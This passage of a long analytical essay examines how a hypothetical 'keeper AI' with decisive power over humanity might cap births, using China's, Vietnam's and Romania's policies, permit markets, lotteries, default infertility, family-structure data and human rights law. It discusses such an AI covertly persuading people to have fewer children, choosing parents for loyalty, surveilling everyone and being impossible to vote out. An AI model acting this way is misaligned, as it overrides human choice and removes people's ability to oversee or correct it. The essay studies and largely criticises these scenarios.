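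Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, lists Xinjiang among nine regions that had more than 7 births per thousand people in 2025, compared with 5.6 nationally. Xinjiang's rate includes its millions of Han residents, so it cannot show whether Uyghur births have recovered.

### Vietnam's repeal and Romania's ban

Vietnam introduced a two-child limit in 1988, for much the same reasons as China. According to Goodkind, a typical fine was two to seven months' income, compared with two to seven years' in China. Party members also risked their careers. Fertility fell to about two children per woman and stayed near that level for years. By 2024 it was 1.9 nationally and about 1.4 in Ho Chi Minh City. In June 2025 Vietnam repealed the limit and let couples decide how many children to have.

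Vietnam ended its two-child limit before its fertility had fallen nearly as far as China's, so its birth rate may recover more easily. But like China, it has about 111 boys born for every 100 girls, so its milder limit did not prevent sex selection.

Romania's 1966 abortion ban used compulsion to raise births. Its exceptions included women over 45 and those who already had four children. The fertility rate rose from 1.9 to 3.7 in a year, but it was back near 2 by the early 1980s as people found illegal abortions and smuggled contraceptives. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government responded by raising the number of children required for an exemption to five and sending doctors into workplaces to examine women for pregnancy. Chinese officials had monitored women's bodies in much the same way to prevent births.

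By 1989 Romania had the highest maternal death rate in Europe, mostly because of unsafe abortions, and more than 100,000 children lived in institutions. The government that replaced Ceaușescu that December legalised abortion within days. Maternal deaths fell by about half in the next year.

### Targets, evasion and the delay in stopping

Targets gave officials a reason to count operations, ignore how people came to have them, and falsify birth counts. In China, parents hid children, and local leaders who would lose their jobs over a high birth rate had little interest in finding them. Some parents registered children of different ages as twins, because a twin birth did not break the rule.

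Hidden births made it harder for the government to tell when the limit had lowered fertility enough. China's 2000 census showed fertility well below replacement, but Wang and colleagues report that the birth planning commission refused to believe it, insisting that the true rate was higher and might soon rebound. Because parents were known to be hiding children, the claim was hard to disprove, and it helped keep the one-child rule in place. An AI that could count people accurately could not use undercounting to justify keeping a cap.

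Fines reduced births. In parts of China where they were twice as high as elsewhere, parents had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children, according to studies that Goodkind cites. But a fine that a film director could pay might ruin a farmer, so the same limit left rich people with much more reproductive freedom than poor people. Women bore most of the physical burden. In Peru, about 12 women were sterilised for every man, although a vasectomy is simpler and safer than female sterilisation.

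How quickly a government stopped limiting births depended largely on whether people could remove it. Indian voters ended the sterilisation drive by voting out the government less than two years after the emergency began. Chinese scholars began campaigning against the one-child rule around 2001, but the government did not announce the end of the rule until 2015. By the time couples could have a second child, nearly all the women sterilised in 1983 were too old to have one.

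## How an AI could ration births

Once a population reaches its cap, births can only replace deaths. If people want more children than that, some will have fewer than they want. Governments that limited births mostly gave every couple in an area the same limit. A keeper AI could do that too, or it could use prices, chance, its own judgement or persuasion. It could also give humans a fixed amount to live on and let them decide how large their population should be.

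To compare these methods, imagine 1,000 couples living under a cap. Each person has the right to one child, so the cap allows 2,000 children. (A real population would need slightly more.) The table shows two ways the couples' wishes might be distributed.

| Children wanted | Couples, if small families are popular | Couples, if large families are popular |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 150 |
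| 2 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 180 | 400 |
| 4 | 70 | 180 |
| 5 | 0 | 70 |
| All children wanted | 1,820 | 2,820 |

### Equal quotas

The simplest rule is that no couple may have more than two children. Nobody has to judge who would make a good parent, and the rich get no advantage. Some people would accept an even stricter quota. The philosopher Sarah Conly, for example, questions in the subtitle of *One child* (2016) whether anyone has a right to more than one.

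A quota can stop people from having children even when there is room for every child that anyone wants. If small families are popular, the couples in the example want 1,820 children, and there are 2,000 places. The two-child rule still stops 250 couples from having 320 of those children, because the couples who want one child or none can't pass on their unused places. As a result, 1,500 children are born and 500 places stay empty. If large families are popular, 650 couples have fewer children than they want, and 150 places still stay empty.

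### Permits that people can trade

In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding suggested letting people sell rights to have children that they did not want to use. Every girl would receive certificates for about 2.2 children, in units of a tenth of a child that he called "deci-children", and a woman would need ten units to have a child legally. De la Croix and Gosseries (2006), in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements*, quote his plan at length. Boulding admitted that the plan mostly made people laugh. He expected buyers to be rich or especially fond of children, and sellers to include "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts, and so on."

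If small families are popular, trade solves the problem in the example. The couples hold 2,000 permits and want to use only 1,820, so the price falls to almost nothing and every couple can have as many children as they want. Boulding thought a price of zero would be ideal.

If large families are popular, no system of trading permits can make room for the other 820 children. Suppose a couple values a permit at 40% of its wealth for a first child, 20% for a second, 10% for a third and 5% for each one after that, whether it is buying or selling. If all the couples are equally rich, the price settles at 10% of a couple's wealth. Every couple who wants one or two children has them, 150 of the 650 couples who want a third have one, and nobody has a fourth.

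Now suppose half the couples are five times as rich as the other half, but both halves want the same numbers of children. The price settles at 20% of a poor couple's wealth, which is 4% of a rich couple's. The rich couples buy enough permits to have all 1,410 children they want. Every poor couple has one child, but of the 425 that want a second child, only 90 have a second. In return, the poor couples receive payments that average about 16% of their wealth.

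Under a system of tradable birth permits, poor couples are allowed a second child, but they sell one of their two permits because they need the money more. In *Critique des droits négociables de procréation*, Gadoury-Sansfaçon (2026) doubts that someone freely consents to the sale if she would have kept her permit had she been better off. He also calls the scheme eugenic, because it lowers the fertility of groups that have often faced discrimination.

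The philosopher Greg Bognar defends tradable permits. In Gadoury-Sansfaçon's summary, he replies that the rich might not buy many permits, because people in rich countries tend to have fewer children as they get richer. He adds that sellers end up with more money, and that a government could buy permits for the poor. Gadoury-Sansfaçon answers that a single payment seldom ends anyone's poverty, and that less inequality in the long run does not help the woman who had to sell.

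Both could be right, depending on the price. In de la Croix and Gosseries's model, each child takes up some of a parent's working time, which costs high earners more. Without permits, the poor therefore have more children than the rich. If permits are cheap, this pattern continues, and the poor pay the rich for permits. A permit costs everyone the same, however, so a high enough price weighs more on the poor than the lost working time weighs on the rich. Rich parents have more children than poor ones once the price rises above

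θ/(1 − φν)

Here θ is the value of a child's free schooling, φ is the share of a parent's time that each child takes, and ν is the number of permits per person. Above that price, money flows from the rich to the poor, but the rich have the children.

If birth permits were tradable, richer people could buy more of them, though a keeper AI could mostly prevent this by giving everyone the same income. But if it supplied everything else free, permits might be almost the only scarce thing people owned. Those who badly wanted children might then offer years of personal service in exchange for a permit, or favours that are harder to equalise than money.

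Later versions of Boulding's plan deal with problems he left open. The sociologist David Heer proposed that a woman whose child died before 18 should receive enough permits to have another. The economist Herman Daly wanted people to receive permits at birth and be able to leave them to their heirs, so that the parents of a girl who died could use hers. *A Market for Human Reproduction Rights* (Lianos, 2017) proposes giving each couple three shares on their wedding day, each worth half a child, and letting people trade them on a world stock exchange. If every couple wanted two children and nobody would sell, each couple could have only one.

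Heer also noticed that Boulding's permits limit births per woman rather than the size of the population. If people live longer, the population grows even when every woman has her share of children. An AI that wanted no more than ten thousand people would have to tie new permits to deaths. It could issue 125 a year if people lived 80 years, but only 12 or 13 if its medicine extended their lives to 800.

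### Lotteries and choice by the AI

A lottery would take money out of the decision. If large families are popular, the AI could guarantee everyone a first and second child and hold a draw for the remaining 150 places. Family sizes would be the same as in a market of equally rich couples, but the AI would choose the parents of third children at random. This treats couples' claims as equal, which a market does not do when some people are richer. It also ignores how much each couple wants another child, so a couple that barely cares may win a place over one that has longed for a third for years.

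If couples had to win a place in the lottery for every child, including the first, each child they wanted would have a 71% chance of getting one. About 70 of the 1,000 couples would then end up childless by bad luck, although there would be room for every couple to have at least one child. Allowing winners to sell their places would turn the lottery back into a permit market.

People could check that a birth lottery was fair by rolling the dice themselves in public, but it would be harder for them to check the AI's own choices of parents. The AI might prefer some parents for genetic reasons, or prefer people who behave as it likes. A. Nobody's forum post *Living with AGI*, about humans kept as emergency caretakers, suggests that an AI might grant permission to have children as a reward for loyal service or exceptional achievement. The post warns that this could cause envy and leave people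 who were refused bitter.

Choosing parents for their loyalty would also breed people for it, to the extent that such traits are heritable. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in which he bred only the tamest foxes. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact. Those foxes came from fur farms, where earlier breeding may already have made them tamer than wild ones, and the result may not apply to people. But ten human generations take only about 300 years, and a keeper AI might rule for much longer.

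### Infertility by default

An AI could also enforce a limit on births by making everyone infertile until it gave them permission to conceive. It could grant permission through a quota, a market, a lottery or its own choice of parents.

If an AI made it impossible to conceive without permission, much of the usual enforcement would be unnecessary, because there would be no unauthorised births to punish. Chinese officials had to find unauthorised pregnancies, press women to end them and punish parents who refused. Permit schemes also have to deal with people who break the rules. Lianos concedes that there is no easy remedy for this, and he expects some married women to become pregnant by accident after selling their shares. De la Croix and Gosseries assume fines large enough to deter everyone, and add that the fines must not harm the children.

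If the AI made people infertile by default but restored fertility at once for anyone who asked, people could have as many children as they chose. Births would probably still fall, because nearly half of all pregnancies today are unintended. Such a system could even increase reproductive freedom if people had agreed to it and it worked the same way for everyone. But as soon as the AI began refusing requests, the system would become a population cap that people could not get around.

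Making people infertile by default would also make every birth depend on the AI's help. If the AI broke down or lost interest in humans, they would die out in about a century unless they could restore their own fertility. Under other kinds of limit, they could go on having children.

### Persuading people to want fewer children

An AI that persuaded people to have small families would not need a rule limiting births. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an extreme example on BBC Radio 4 in 2019. He imagined an AI that is told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and works out that the easiest way is to get rid of humans. According to Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, Russell added that an AI forbidden to kill anyone might instead convince people to have fewer children until no humans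 were left.

An AI could shrink the human population without a sudden collapse in births. At one child per woman, eight billion people would be gone after about 33 generations, or a thousand years. A keeper AI could use the same method but would stop at its target population.

Television has already had a small effect of this kind. The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found in 2012 that fertility fell in parts of Brazil after they began receiving Globo, a network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children. Globo showed everyone the same programmes, whereas an AI could talk to each person separately for years.

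Very low birth rates in places such as Singapore suggest that an AI could condition people to have fewer children without causing resentment and covert rebellion, even though the urge to reproduce is strong. Hundreds of millions of people already have one child or none without any AI influencing them. Over a longer period, though, persuasion could become less effective. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin pointed out that people who ignore appeals to have fewer children leave more descendants than people who listen, so if children take after their parents, the appeals gradually stop working. An AI would have to keep finding new ways to persuade the people who had resisted the old ones.

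Whether people persuaded in this way choose freely depends partly on how the AI persuades them. A couple who know what the AI wants and agree with the true reasons it gives have probably made a free choice, but a couple who stay childless because it lied to them about the dangers of pregnancy have not. Many cases would fall in between. For example, the AI might tell only the truth but pick which truths each person hears, or introduce people to friends who don't want children.

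One test for such cases is whether people would stand by their decision after learning what the AI had done and why. Secret persuasion often fails this test, which gives an AI a good reason to hide it. But an AI that could change what people want might also make them approve of the change. Soares's worry that people might endorse every step towards a result they would once have rejected applies here too.

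Relatives, advertisers and priests also influence ordinary parents, but they push in different directions, and none controls all the others. A keeper AI could control nearly everything a person hears. Even if every couple chose freely, each would have decided only about its own children, and in Russell's example nobody is ever asked whether humanity should end.

### A fixed budget

The main alternative to limiting births is for the AI to give humanity a fixed supply of energy and materials and let people decide how many of them will share it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such a future, in which humans live as well as their share allows but can never get a larger one.

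Suppose the AI gives eight billion people a fixed budget of 80 trillion watts, or 10,000 watts each. More births wouldn't increase the energy it gives them, so it would have no need to limit births to save energy. If it had promised 10,000 watts to every child as well, the total would keep rising with the population. Under the fixed budget, each person's share shrinks instead. If the population grows by 1% a year, the share halves every 69 years, and after about 460 years it is down to the 100 watts that a human body uses. Well before then, there would be too little energy to grow enough food.

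In an ordinary economy, population growth need not make people poorer. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weigh the need to share natural resources among more people against the extra inventions those people produce. Their estimates suggest that a slightly larger population would probably raise incomes in the long run. People living under a keeper AI could not count on this, because the AI would probably have made most useful inventions already, and no invention would enlarge the budget.

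Much would depend on whether people shared one budget or each family had its own. If ten thousand people shared it equally, one more child would reduce everyone's share by only about 0.01%, so the parents would bear almost none of the loss. Hardin, writing about this situation, thought society would not need to control family size if each family depended only on its own resources, but that a welfare state makes everyone pay for other people's children.

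An AI could instead give each family its own share, to divide among its descendants. A couple with four children would leave each of them half as much as each parent had, and after five generations at that rate, each descendant would have a thirty-second of the original share. Parents would have a strong reason to stop at two. But the people who went hungry would be children who had no say in how many siblings they had.

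Communities could also own shares and set their own rules. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post on how humanity might avoid living at the edge of subsistence, suggests that nations or even families could limit their own numbers if they were secure enough to keep outsiders away. A keeper AI could guarantee their borders. People would then have some choice of rules, as long as another community would take them in. But human leaders could bring back the same quotas, permits and lotteries inside each community, and some might be much harsher than the AI, particularly to women.

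A fixed budget also works only if the AI keeps to it. An AI that cared about living people might step in when children began to starve, and parents who expected this would have less reason to limit how many children they had. An AI indifferent enough to let the children starve would not create this expectation. For people who can agree on their own limits, a fixed budget still leaves far more reproductive freedom than a cap on births, because they can change their own rules if those work badly.

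### How an AI's enforcement would differ from a state's

A keeper AI could count everyone accurately and would probably discover a pregnancy within days, so it would not depend on local officials who might overlook births, as China did. Gadoury-Sansfaçon objects that even a permit market would require constant surveillance, and an AI could watch people far more closely than any ministry. Few of the children whom Chinese parents hid would have been born under an AI.

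Better detection could also make enforcement gentler. An AI would not need sterilization targets like those in India and Peru, and it could prevent a conception instead of ending a pregnancy. It would not have to punish people who still evaded the limit. Heer suggested that a government could respond to unlicensed births by buying the same number of permits on the market. An AI could do the same or issue fewer permits the next year, which would spread the burden over everyone and spare the child.

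An AI might also be fairer. Nobody could bribe it, it would have no relatives to favour, and it could share the burden evenly between men and women. But this isn't guaranteed, since an AI can have biases of its own. GPT-4o's answers put very different values on lives in different countries, and an AI with similar preferences could act on them with no officials to refuse its orders.

The greatest difference is that Indians voted out the government behind their sterilisation drive, whereas people could not vote out the AI. Nobody expects limits on births to be the most likely cause of revolt among humans kept by an AI, and China's one-child rule lasted 35 years without a revolt that threatened the government. A revolt against an AI with decisive power would almost certainly fail. People might still persuade the AI to relax a limit that no longer served its goals, but they would have a much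 weaker case if the limit worked as the AI intended.

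## Family life when the population cannot grow

Under a population cap, most people could still grow up with a brother or sister and have children of their own, because a stationary population, one whose size and age structure stay constant, needs about two children per woman. Family life would be much stranger while the AI was reducing the population, because most people would have one child or none.

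If every woman has one child at 30 and everyone lives to 80, each generation is half the size of the last, so about 10% of people are under 18 and 35% are over 65. In a stationary population with the same lifespans, the figures are 22.5% and 19%. Wang, Dessalles and Chou (2022), in *Modelling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age*, also find that birth limits leave a smaller and older population. In their model, couples can have any number of children but must wait between births, a rule that could be easier to accept than a one-child limit.

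The shrinking could go on for centuries. Once it ended, people could have about twice as many children each.

### How close two children comes to what people want

Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children* reports a July 2025 poll in which 40% of American adults said the ideal number of children was two, 42% said three or more, 4% said one and 2% said none. If these adults wanted the number of children they called ideal, a one-child rule would prevent 82% of them from having as many as they wanted, and a two-child rule would prevent 42%.

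The average ideal in Gallup's poll was 2.7 children, and a stationary population would have room for a little under four-fifths of that number. But Starkey (2022), in *"Ideal Family Size" Does Not Equal Desired Fertility*, points out that Gallup asks about the ideal number for "a family", not how many children people want themselves. American women currently have about 1.6 children each, well below what a stationary population would allow.

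Part of that gap probably comes from obstacles that a keeper AI could remove. Gallup's possible explanations include the cost of housing and childcare, and people marrying later. A 14-country survey by the United Nations' population agency (UNFPA, 2025) found that one in five people do not expect to have the number of children they want. UNFPA's *Fertility fallacy* says that most of them expect to have fewer, or none. If a keeper AI removed those obstacles, the cap might become the main thing stopping people from having as many children as they want.

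Some women can have larger families even if the average is about two children each. If 15% of women have no children, 15% have one and 15% have two, the other 55% can have three each, and the average is 2.1.

Anyone who wanted five children would probably still be disappointed. Gallup found that Americans who attend religious services at least monthly are more likely than others to favour three or more children, so a cap would be hardest on some religious communities. It would also frustrate people who remarry and want a child with their new partner. About half of couples with two children have two boys or two girls, and some of them would want to try for a child of the other sex.

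### Why longer lives leave room for fewer births

In a stationary population, if B people are born each year and live L years on average, the population N is B × L. Births per year are therefore

B = N/L

A million people who live 80 years can have 12,500 births a year. If they live 1,000 years, they can have only 1,000. The table assumes that everyone lives exactly the average lifespan.

| Lifespan in years | Births a year | People under 18 | Share under 18 | Adults per child |
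|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12,500 | 225,000 | 22.5% | 3.4 |
| 150 | 6,700 | 120,000 | 12% | 7.3 |
| 300 | 3,300 | 60,000 | 6% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 18,000 | 1.8% | 55 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,800 | 0.18% | 555 |

People who did not age would die at unpredictable times, mostly in accidents. *Population aging and endogenous economic growth* gives a formula for the age structure when the risk of death is the same at every age. In a stationary population, the share under 18 is 1 − e^(−18/L), where L is the average lifespan in years. That share is 20% for an average lifespan of 80 years and 1.8% for 1,000.

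Each woman still has about two children over her life, however long she lives. But a mother whose children are two years apart has a child under 18 for 20 years, which is a quarter of an 80-year life and only 2% of a 1,000-year one. If people never die, the cap allows no births.

The change to longer lives would be hardest on people who were young when it happened. Suppose a million people live to 80 and women have both their children at about 30. The AI then stops people from ageing, so that only accidents kill them, at a rate of one person in a thousand each year. If the population is already at its cap, births must immediately fall from 12,500 a year to 1,000. The women and girls under 30, about 187,500 of them, would otherwise have had 375,000 children.

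If the AI kept all the humans fertile and let the oldest have children first, the youngest would wait more than 300 years for their turn. If they still lost their fertility at 45, at least three-quarters would never have a child.

An AI could avoid much of this by raising the cap a little. If nobody in this example ever died and each woman had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the population would level off below 1.4 million. With two children per woman, it would grow by 12,500 a year forever.

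Real populations might also grow slowly if people stopped ageing. Fight Aging!'s *A Reminder That Overpopulation Will Never Be an Issue* quotes a study by Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova that found population changes are "surprisingly small and slow" even after dramatic life extension. In their projection for Sweden, ending ageing after 60 increased the population by only about a fifth in a century. The Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on longer lives, sponsored the work, but the result is plausible because Swedish women have fewer than two children on average.

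*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* argues that longer lives would probably reduce the burden of population, since countries where people live long, such as Japan and Italy, have shrinking populations. But people there have small families for many other reasons too, and slow growth doesn't help people who have already reached a cap.

### Whether long-lived people should give up having children

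In *New Methuselahs* (2018), the philosopher John K. Davis proposes a policy he calls Forced Choice, which would let people extend their lives only if they agreed to limit how many children they had. Someone who lives 1,000 years takes up a place that a dozen people could have occupied in succession, so it seems fair to ask that person not to have many children. Anyone who would rather have a large family could refuse life extension and live an ordinary lifespan.

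This choice is much easier for some people than for others. Those who never wanted children would gain centuries of life and give up nothing, while those who badly wanted several would have to give up either the children or most of the years they could have lived. People might choose at 25 and regret it at 125. An AI could let someone who chose a longer life have children later instead, but someone who has already had four children can't undo that.

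Other philosophers have criticised the wish for a much longer life. Leon Kass, who later chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argued in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001) that this wish conflicts with the wish for children, because having children means accepting that they will take our place. Hans Jonas had argued in 1992 that death makes room for newcomers who see the world with fresh eyes.

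Even if Kass and Jonas are right, it is much harder to show that anyone has a duty to make room. Making room for a child may require somebody to die, whereas refusing to have one takes no existing person's life. John Harris's *Immortal Ethics* (2004) discusses what a society might have to do if long lives left no space for new people. One possibility, which he called "generational cleansing," was to decide how long each generation should live and then ensure that its members died.

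A keeper AI might not let people choose between a longer life and having children. Davis's case for limiting births depends on people accepting a longer life in return, so it would not justify an AI that stopped everyone's ageing without asking and then banned children. If the AI did offer a choice, a rule that let each family replace its own dead would give people who wanted a child a reason to hope that a grandparent died. Putting every place freed by a death into a common pool would mostly remove that pressure.

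### Siblings, cousins and living ancestors

A limit on births also affects how many relatives people have. If every couple has exactly k children for several generations, each person has k − 1 siblings, 2(k − 1) aunts and uncles, and 2k(k − 1) first cousins. With one child per couple, people have no siblings, aunts, uncles, or first cousins.

People have more relatives when family sizes vary, even if the average stays the same, because large families contain more of the children. The table counts relatives over a whole lifetime and assumes that nobody dies young. In the rows where family size varies, it follows the Poisson distribution from Collins and Page's fertility model.

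| Children per couple | Siblings | Aunts and uncles | First cousins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on average | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exactly two | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Two on average | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Exactly three | 2 | 4 | 12 |

A strict two-child rule gives people half as many cousins as a flexible limit with the same number of births. Childless people would also benefit from the flexible limit, since they would have about four nieces and nephews instead of two.

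Low birth rates are already shrinking families without a cap. *Projections of human kinship for all countries* (Alburez-Gutierrez, Williams and Caswell, 2023) combined UN birth and death rates with a mathematical model of family trees. It estimated that a 65-year-old woman had 41 living relatives on average in 1950 and will have 25 in 2095. The projected fall is from 82 to 24 in Zimbabwe and from 18 to 13 in Italy, where families were already small.

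Family structure is changing especially sharply in China because of the one-child rule and earlier birth limits. A girl born there in 1950 had about 11 cousins at birth, while one born in 2095 is projected to have about 1.1. She is also projected to have 5.3 living great-grandparents, up from 1.7 in 1950. A 65-year-old Chinese woman had about 15 grandchildren in 1950 and is projected to have 1.3 in 2095. These projections use UN forecasts from 2022, and China's fertility has since fallen to very low levels, so the numbers of cousins and grandchildren may be smaller than projected.

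Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that many of the extra great-grandparents may be too frail to help with children and may need care themselves. A keeper AI with good medicine could keep them healthy and look after anyone without relatives to do so. The main loss from having few cousins would then be their company.

If people lived much longer, many more generations would be alive at once. The number is about equal to lifespan divided by the age at which people have children. That is between two and three today, but it would be 33 if people lived 1,000 years and still had children at 30. In a stationary population of a million, each generation would then have only about 30,000 people. At an average of two children per person, someone's fifteenth generation of descendants would exceed 30,000 if no two branches of the family joined, so many branches would have to join within about 450 years.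 A 900-year-old might well be an ancestor of nearly every child alive.

People could instead spread their children over their long lives. If a woman had two children at random times between the ages of 20 and 920, they would be born 300 years apart on average. The chance that both would be under 18 at the same time is about 4%, so nearly everyone would grow up like an only child despite having a sibling.

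### What happens to only children

The best-known evidence that growing up without siblings is harmful comes from Beijing. For *Little Emperors* (2013), Cameron, Erkal and colleagues recruited about 400 adults born in 1975, 1978, 1980 or 1983 and had them play games for money. In one game, a player could send any part of 100 yuan to a stranger. The researchers tripled the amount, and the stranger decided how much to send back. In another, players could bet up to 100 yuan on a coin flip that paid three times the stake.

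Like Chen and Gietel-Basten, the researchers compared people born before and after the one-child rule, because parents who choose to have one child may differ from other parents. People born after the rule were about 43 percentage points more likely to be only children. By dividing the difference between the groups by roughly 0.43, the researchers could estimate the effect of being an only child on someone who would otherwise have had a sibling.

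In a working paper with the same title, Cameron, Erkal and colleagues (2011) estimated that becoming an only child because of the rule made people send 16 yuan less and return a share about 11 percentage points smaller. They also bet 19 yuan less and were 20 percentage points less likely to choose to compete for pay, though only children did better at the arithmetic task in that game. There was no statistically significant drop in generosity when they simply divided money with a stranger.

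In *Are only-children different?* (2022), Carlsson, Lampi and colleagues tested 782 adults in three other Chinese cities, where the stricter form of the rule began at different times. They found no significant effect on cooperation, competition, bargaining or patience. People born after the rule began were slightly more willing to take risks, the opposite of the Beijing result. A university expansion in 1999 may explain part of that difference.

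Carlsson and colleagues cast doubt on the Beijing findings about risk and competition, but they did not run the trust game, so they did not test the most worrying finding. Their estimates were also imprecise. In the cooperation game, where players could put up to 20 tokens into a shared fund, the results are compatible with only children giving anywhere from six tokens fewer than others to four more.

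Larger surveys outside China have found very small differences in personality between only children and people with siblings. *Only Children in the 21st Century* (Stronge, Shaver and colleagues, 2019) compared 20,592 New Zealand adults with and without siblings. By their own account, only children were slightly more neurotic and open to experience, and slightly less conscientious, honest and humble, but none of these differences exceeded 0.11 standard deviations. In a random pair of one adult with siblings and one without, the only child would have the lower score for honesty and humility 52.5% of the time.

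Studies comparing the mental health of only children and children with siblings have mixed results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health status of secondary school students*, pooled 39 Chinese studies with 25,684 students and found no significant difference (0.04 standard deviations). In *Is only-child status associated with a higher blood pressure in adolescence?*, German adolescents without siblings had a slightly better quality of life, with an average score of 73.4 against 72.5 for those with siblings. In *Association of Birth Order With Mental Health Problems, Self-Esteem, Resilience, and Happiness*, Japanese only children had more behavioural difficulties than last-born children, but birth order explained less than 1% of the variation between children.

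Evidence on adult health is more limited. *The midlife health of only children* cites Swedish research that found more cardiovascular disease among only children, but describes the findings across countries as inconsistent.

These studies give little reason to expect that most only children would turn out badly. But they come from societies where only children had other young relatives. The people in the Beijing experiment had 7.6 cousins on average, while the grandchildren of people under a strict one-child rule would have none. Nobody has studied a whole society without siblings, cousins or aunts, or one where children make up 2% of the population.

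### Wanting a child and not having one

Research on infertility gives some idea of how a birth limit could affect people who remain childless against their wishes. *The Economics of Infertility* (Bögl, Moshfegh and colleagues, 2024) used records covering the whole Swedish population to compare women whose first attempt to conceive after starting fertility treatment failed with women whose first attempt succeeded. It made this comparison because the outcome of the first attempt is hard to predict.

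Women who had not given birth within five years of the failure were 48% more likely to fill a prescription for mental health medication. Their partners also used more of this medication, and couples who remained infertile were six percentage points more likely to divorce. In the long run, the women earned no more than those who became mothers.

Martinenghi and Naghsh-Nejad (2025), in *Career, Family, and IVF*, found a similar effect on mental health in Australia. They compared women who were still childless five years after starting in vitro fertilisation (IVF) with those who had conceived. The childless women had worse mental health for up to five years, as measured by their prescriptions and use of mental health services. Unlike the Swedish women, they earned more than the mothers, though their incomes had fallen during treatment.

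Fertility treatment is stressful, but that probably doesn't explain all the lasting harm. In research summarised by Population Europe, couples who conceived through medically assisted reproduction gradually recovered their mental health. *Parenthood and mental health throughout the life course* also found that parents had better mental health than childless people at every level of education. This is weaker evidence, because people in good mental health may be more likely to become parents.

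The Swedish couples were willing to pay up to a third of their yearly disposable income for a course of IVF with about a 40% chance of a child. People who go through such treatment want children badly, so the average person refused a child by an AI might suffer less. But infertility is usually bad luck, and people may find it harder to accept a refusal from someone who could have let them have a child.

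Childlessness might also hurt less during a steep population decline, because few of a person's friends would have children, and people who expected to live for centuries could hope to be allowed a child later. Neither study shows whether these things would comfort people. The studies also don't measure the harm of being refused a third child, which is probably smaller than the harm of having none. If so, an AI that wanted to limit the harm would guarantee everyone a first child before allowing anyone a third.

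### Having a child by permission

There seems to be no good evidence on how needing permission to have a child affects parents after the birth. Official rules in China limited family size for hundreds of millions of parents, but most research on them has dealt with birth rates, sex ratios and the children's personalities. It would be hard to separate the effects of needing permission from those of having only one child or fearing fines and forced operations.

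A few hints come from China. The psychologist Toni Falbo told Scientific American that Chinese parents were under great pressure to make their child "the best possible because they only had one." Only children in the Beijing experiment were less likely to say their parents had encouraged them to trust others. Parents given a scarce place might feel similar pressure to prove that their child deserved it, especially if they knew couples who had been refused.

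Much would depend on whether the AI's power over the family ended at conception. Adoptive parents usually need an agency's approval before they can take a child home, but once the adoption is final, the law treats them much like other parents. Couples who conceive through IVF depend on a clinic, but the clinic has no say in how they raise the child. If permission from an AI worked this way, and nearly everyone received it, parents might come to think of it as paperwork.

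If an AI could take a child away, or refuse parents a second one because of how they had behaved, it would have power over them for as long as they were raising children or hoped for another. They would have good reason to hide any criticism of the AI and to teach their children to do the same. The AI might never use that power, but parents could not be sure of this.

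## Whether a birth limit can be justified

Much of the cruelty of birth limits in China, India and Peru came from how officials enforced them, and a keeper AI could avoid most of it. Suppose two populations live under the same two-child rule, enforced equally gently. One population adopted the rule by vote, while an AI imposed it on the other. If a birth limit is wrong in itself, both populations suffer the same wrong, but if only the second rule is wrong, the problem is that an AI imposed it.

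### What human rights law protects

In 1968, delegates from 84 states at a United Nations human rights conference in Tehran proclaimed that parents have a basic human right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and how far apart. According to UNFPA's *International Conference on Human Rights*, no earlier global agreement had affirmed this right.

The states also had motives other than concern for parents. The historian Roman Birke, in *UN Resolution on Human Rights Aspects of Family Planning (1968)*, writes that post-war fears of overpopulation peaked around the time of the conference. *What does a right to family planning mean*, published by C-Fam, a campaign group critical of UN population policy, argues that the states created no new right in Tehran and merely used the language of rights to endorse foreign aid for limiting population growth. It traces the word "responsibly"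 to the same fears. This is a hostile reading, but the word does allow governments to call having a fourth child in a crowded country irresponsible.

The Tehran Proclamation is not legally binding, but CEDAW, the women's rights convention that the United Nations adopted in 1979, binds the states that join it. Article 16 requires them to give men and women equal rights to choose, again "freely and responsibly", how many children to have and when. Read literally, this is a rule about equality, and a government that allowed every man and woman one child would be treating them equally. China ratified the convention in 1980, the same year the Communist Party announced the one-child rule nationally.

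In 1994 the CEDAW committee, which monitors the treaty, took a much stricter view, declaring that decisions about having children must not be "limited by spouse, parent, partner or Government". Its recommendations influence how lawyers read the treaty, but they do not bind states.

The same year, governments at the United Nations population conference in Cairo agreed on a programme that also rejects compulsion: "Any form of coercion has no part to play." They agreed that people should consider their responsibilities towards the community when deciding how many children to have. They accepted that governments may have population goals, but encouraged the use of education and voluntary measures, and said governments should not give family planning workers quotas.

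An enforced cap is wrong by the standards of the Cairo programme and the CEDAW committee, even if an elected government imposes it. No court could enforce those standards against a keeper AI, but they show what many governments have accepted as decent treatment. The Cairo programme also argues against coercion partly from experience, stating that family planning has shown that informed people will act responsibly. That part of the argument would fail if a population with good education and contraception kept growing until it ran short of food.

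### Whether a cap would be genocide

Article II(d) of the 1948 *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* includes "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group" among five acts that can amount to genocide. The act is genocide only if whoever commits it has an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part," a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". China's one-child rule was plainly intended to prevent births among the Han majority, but its purpose was not to destroy them.

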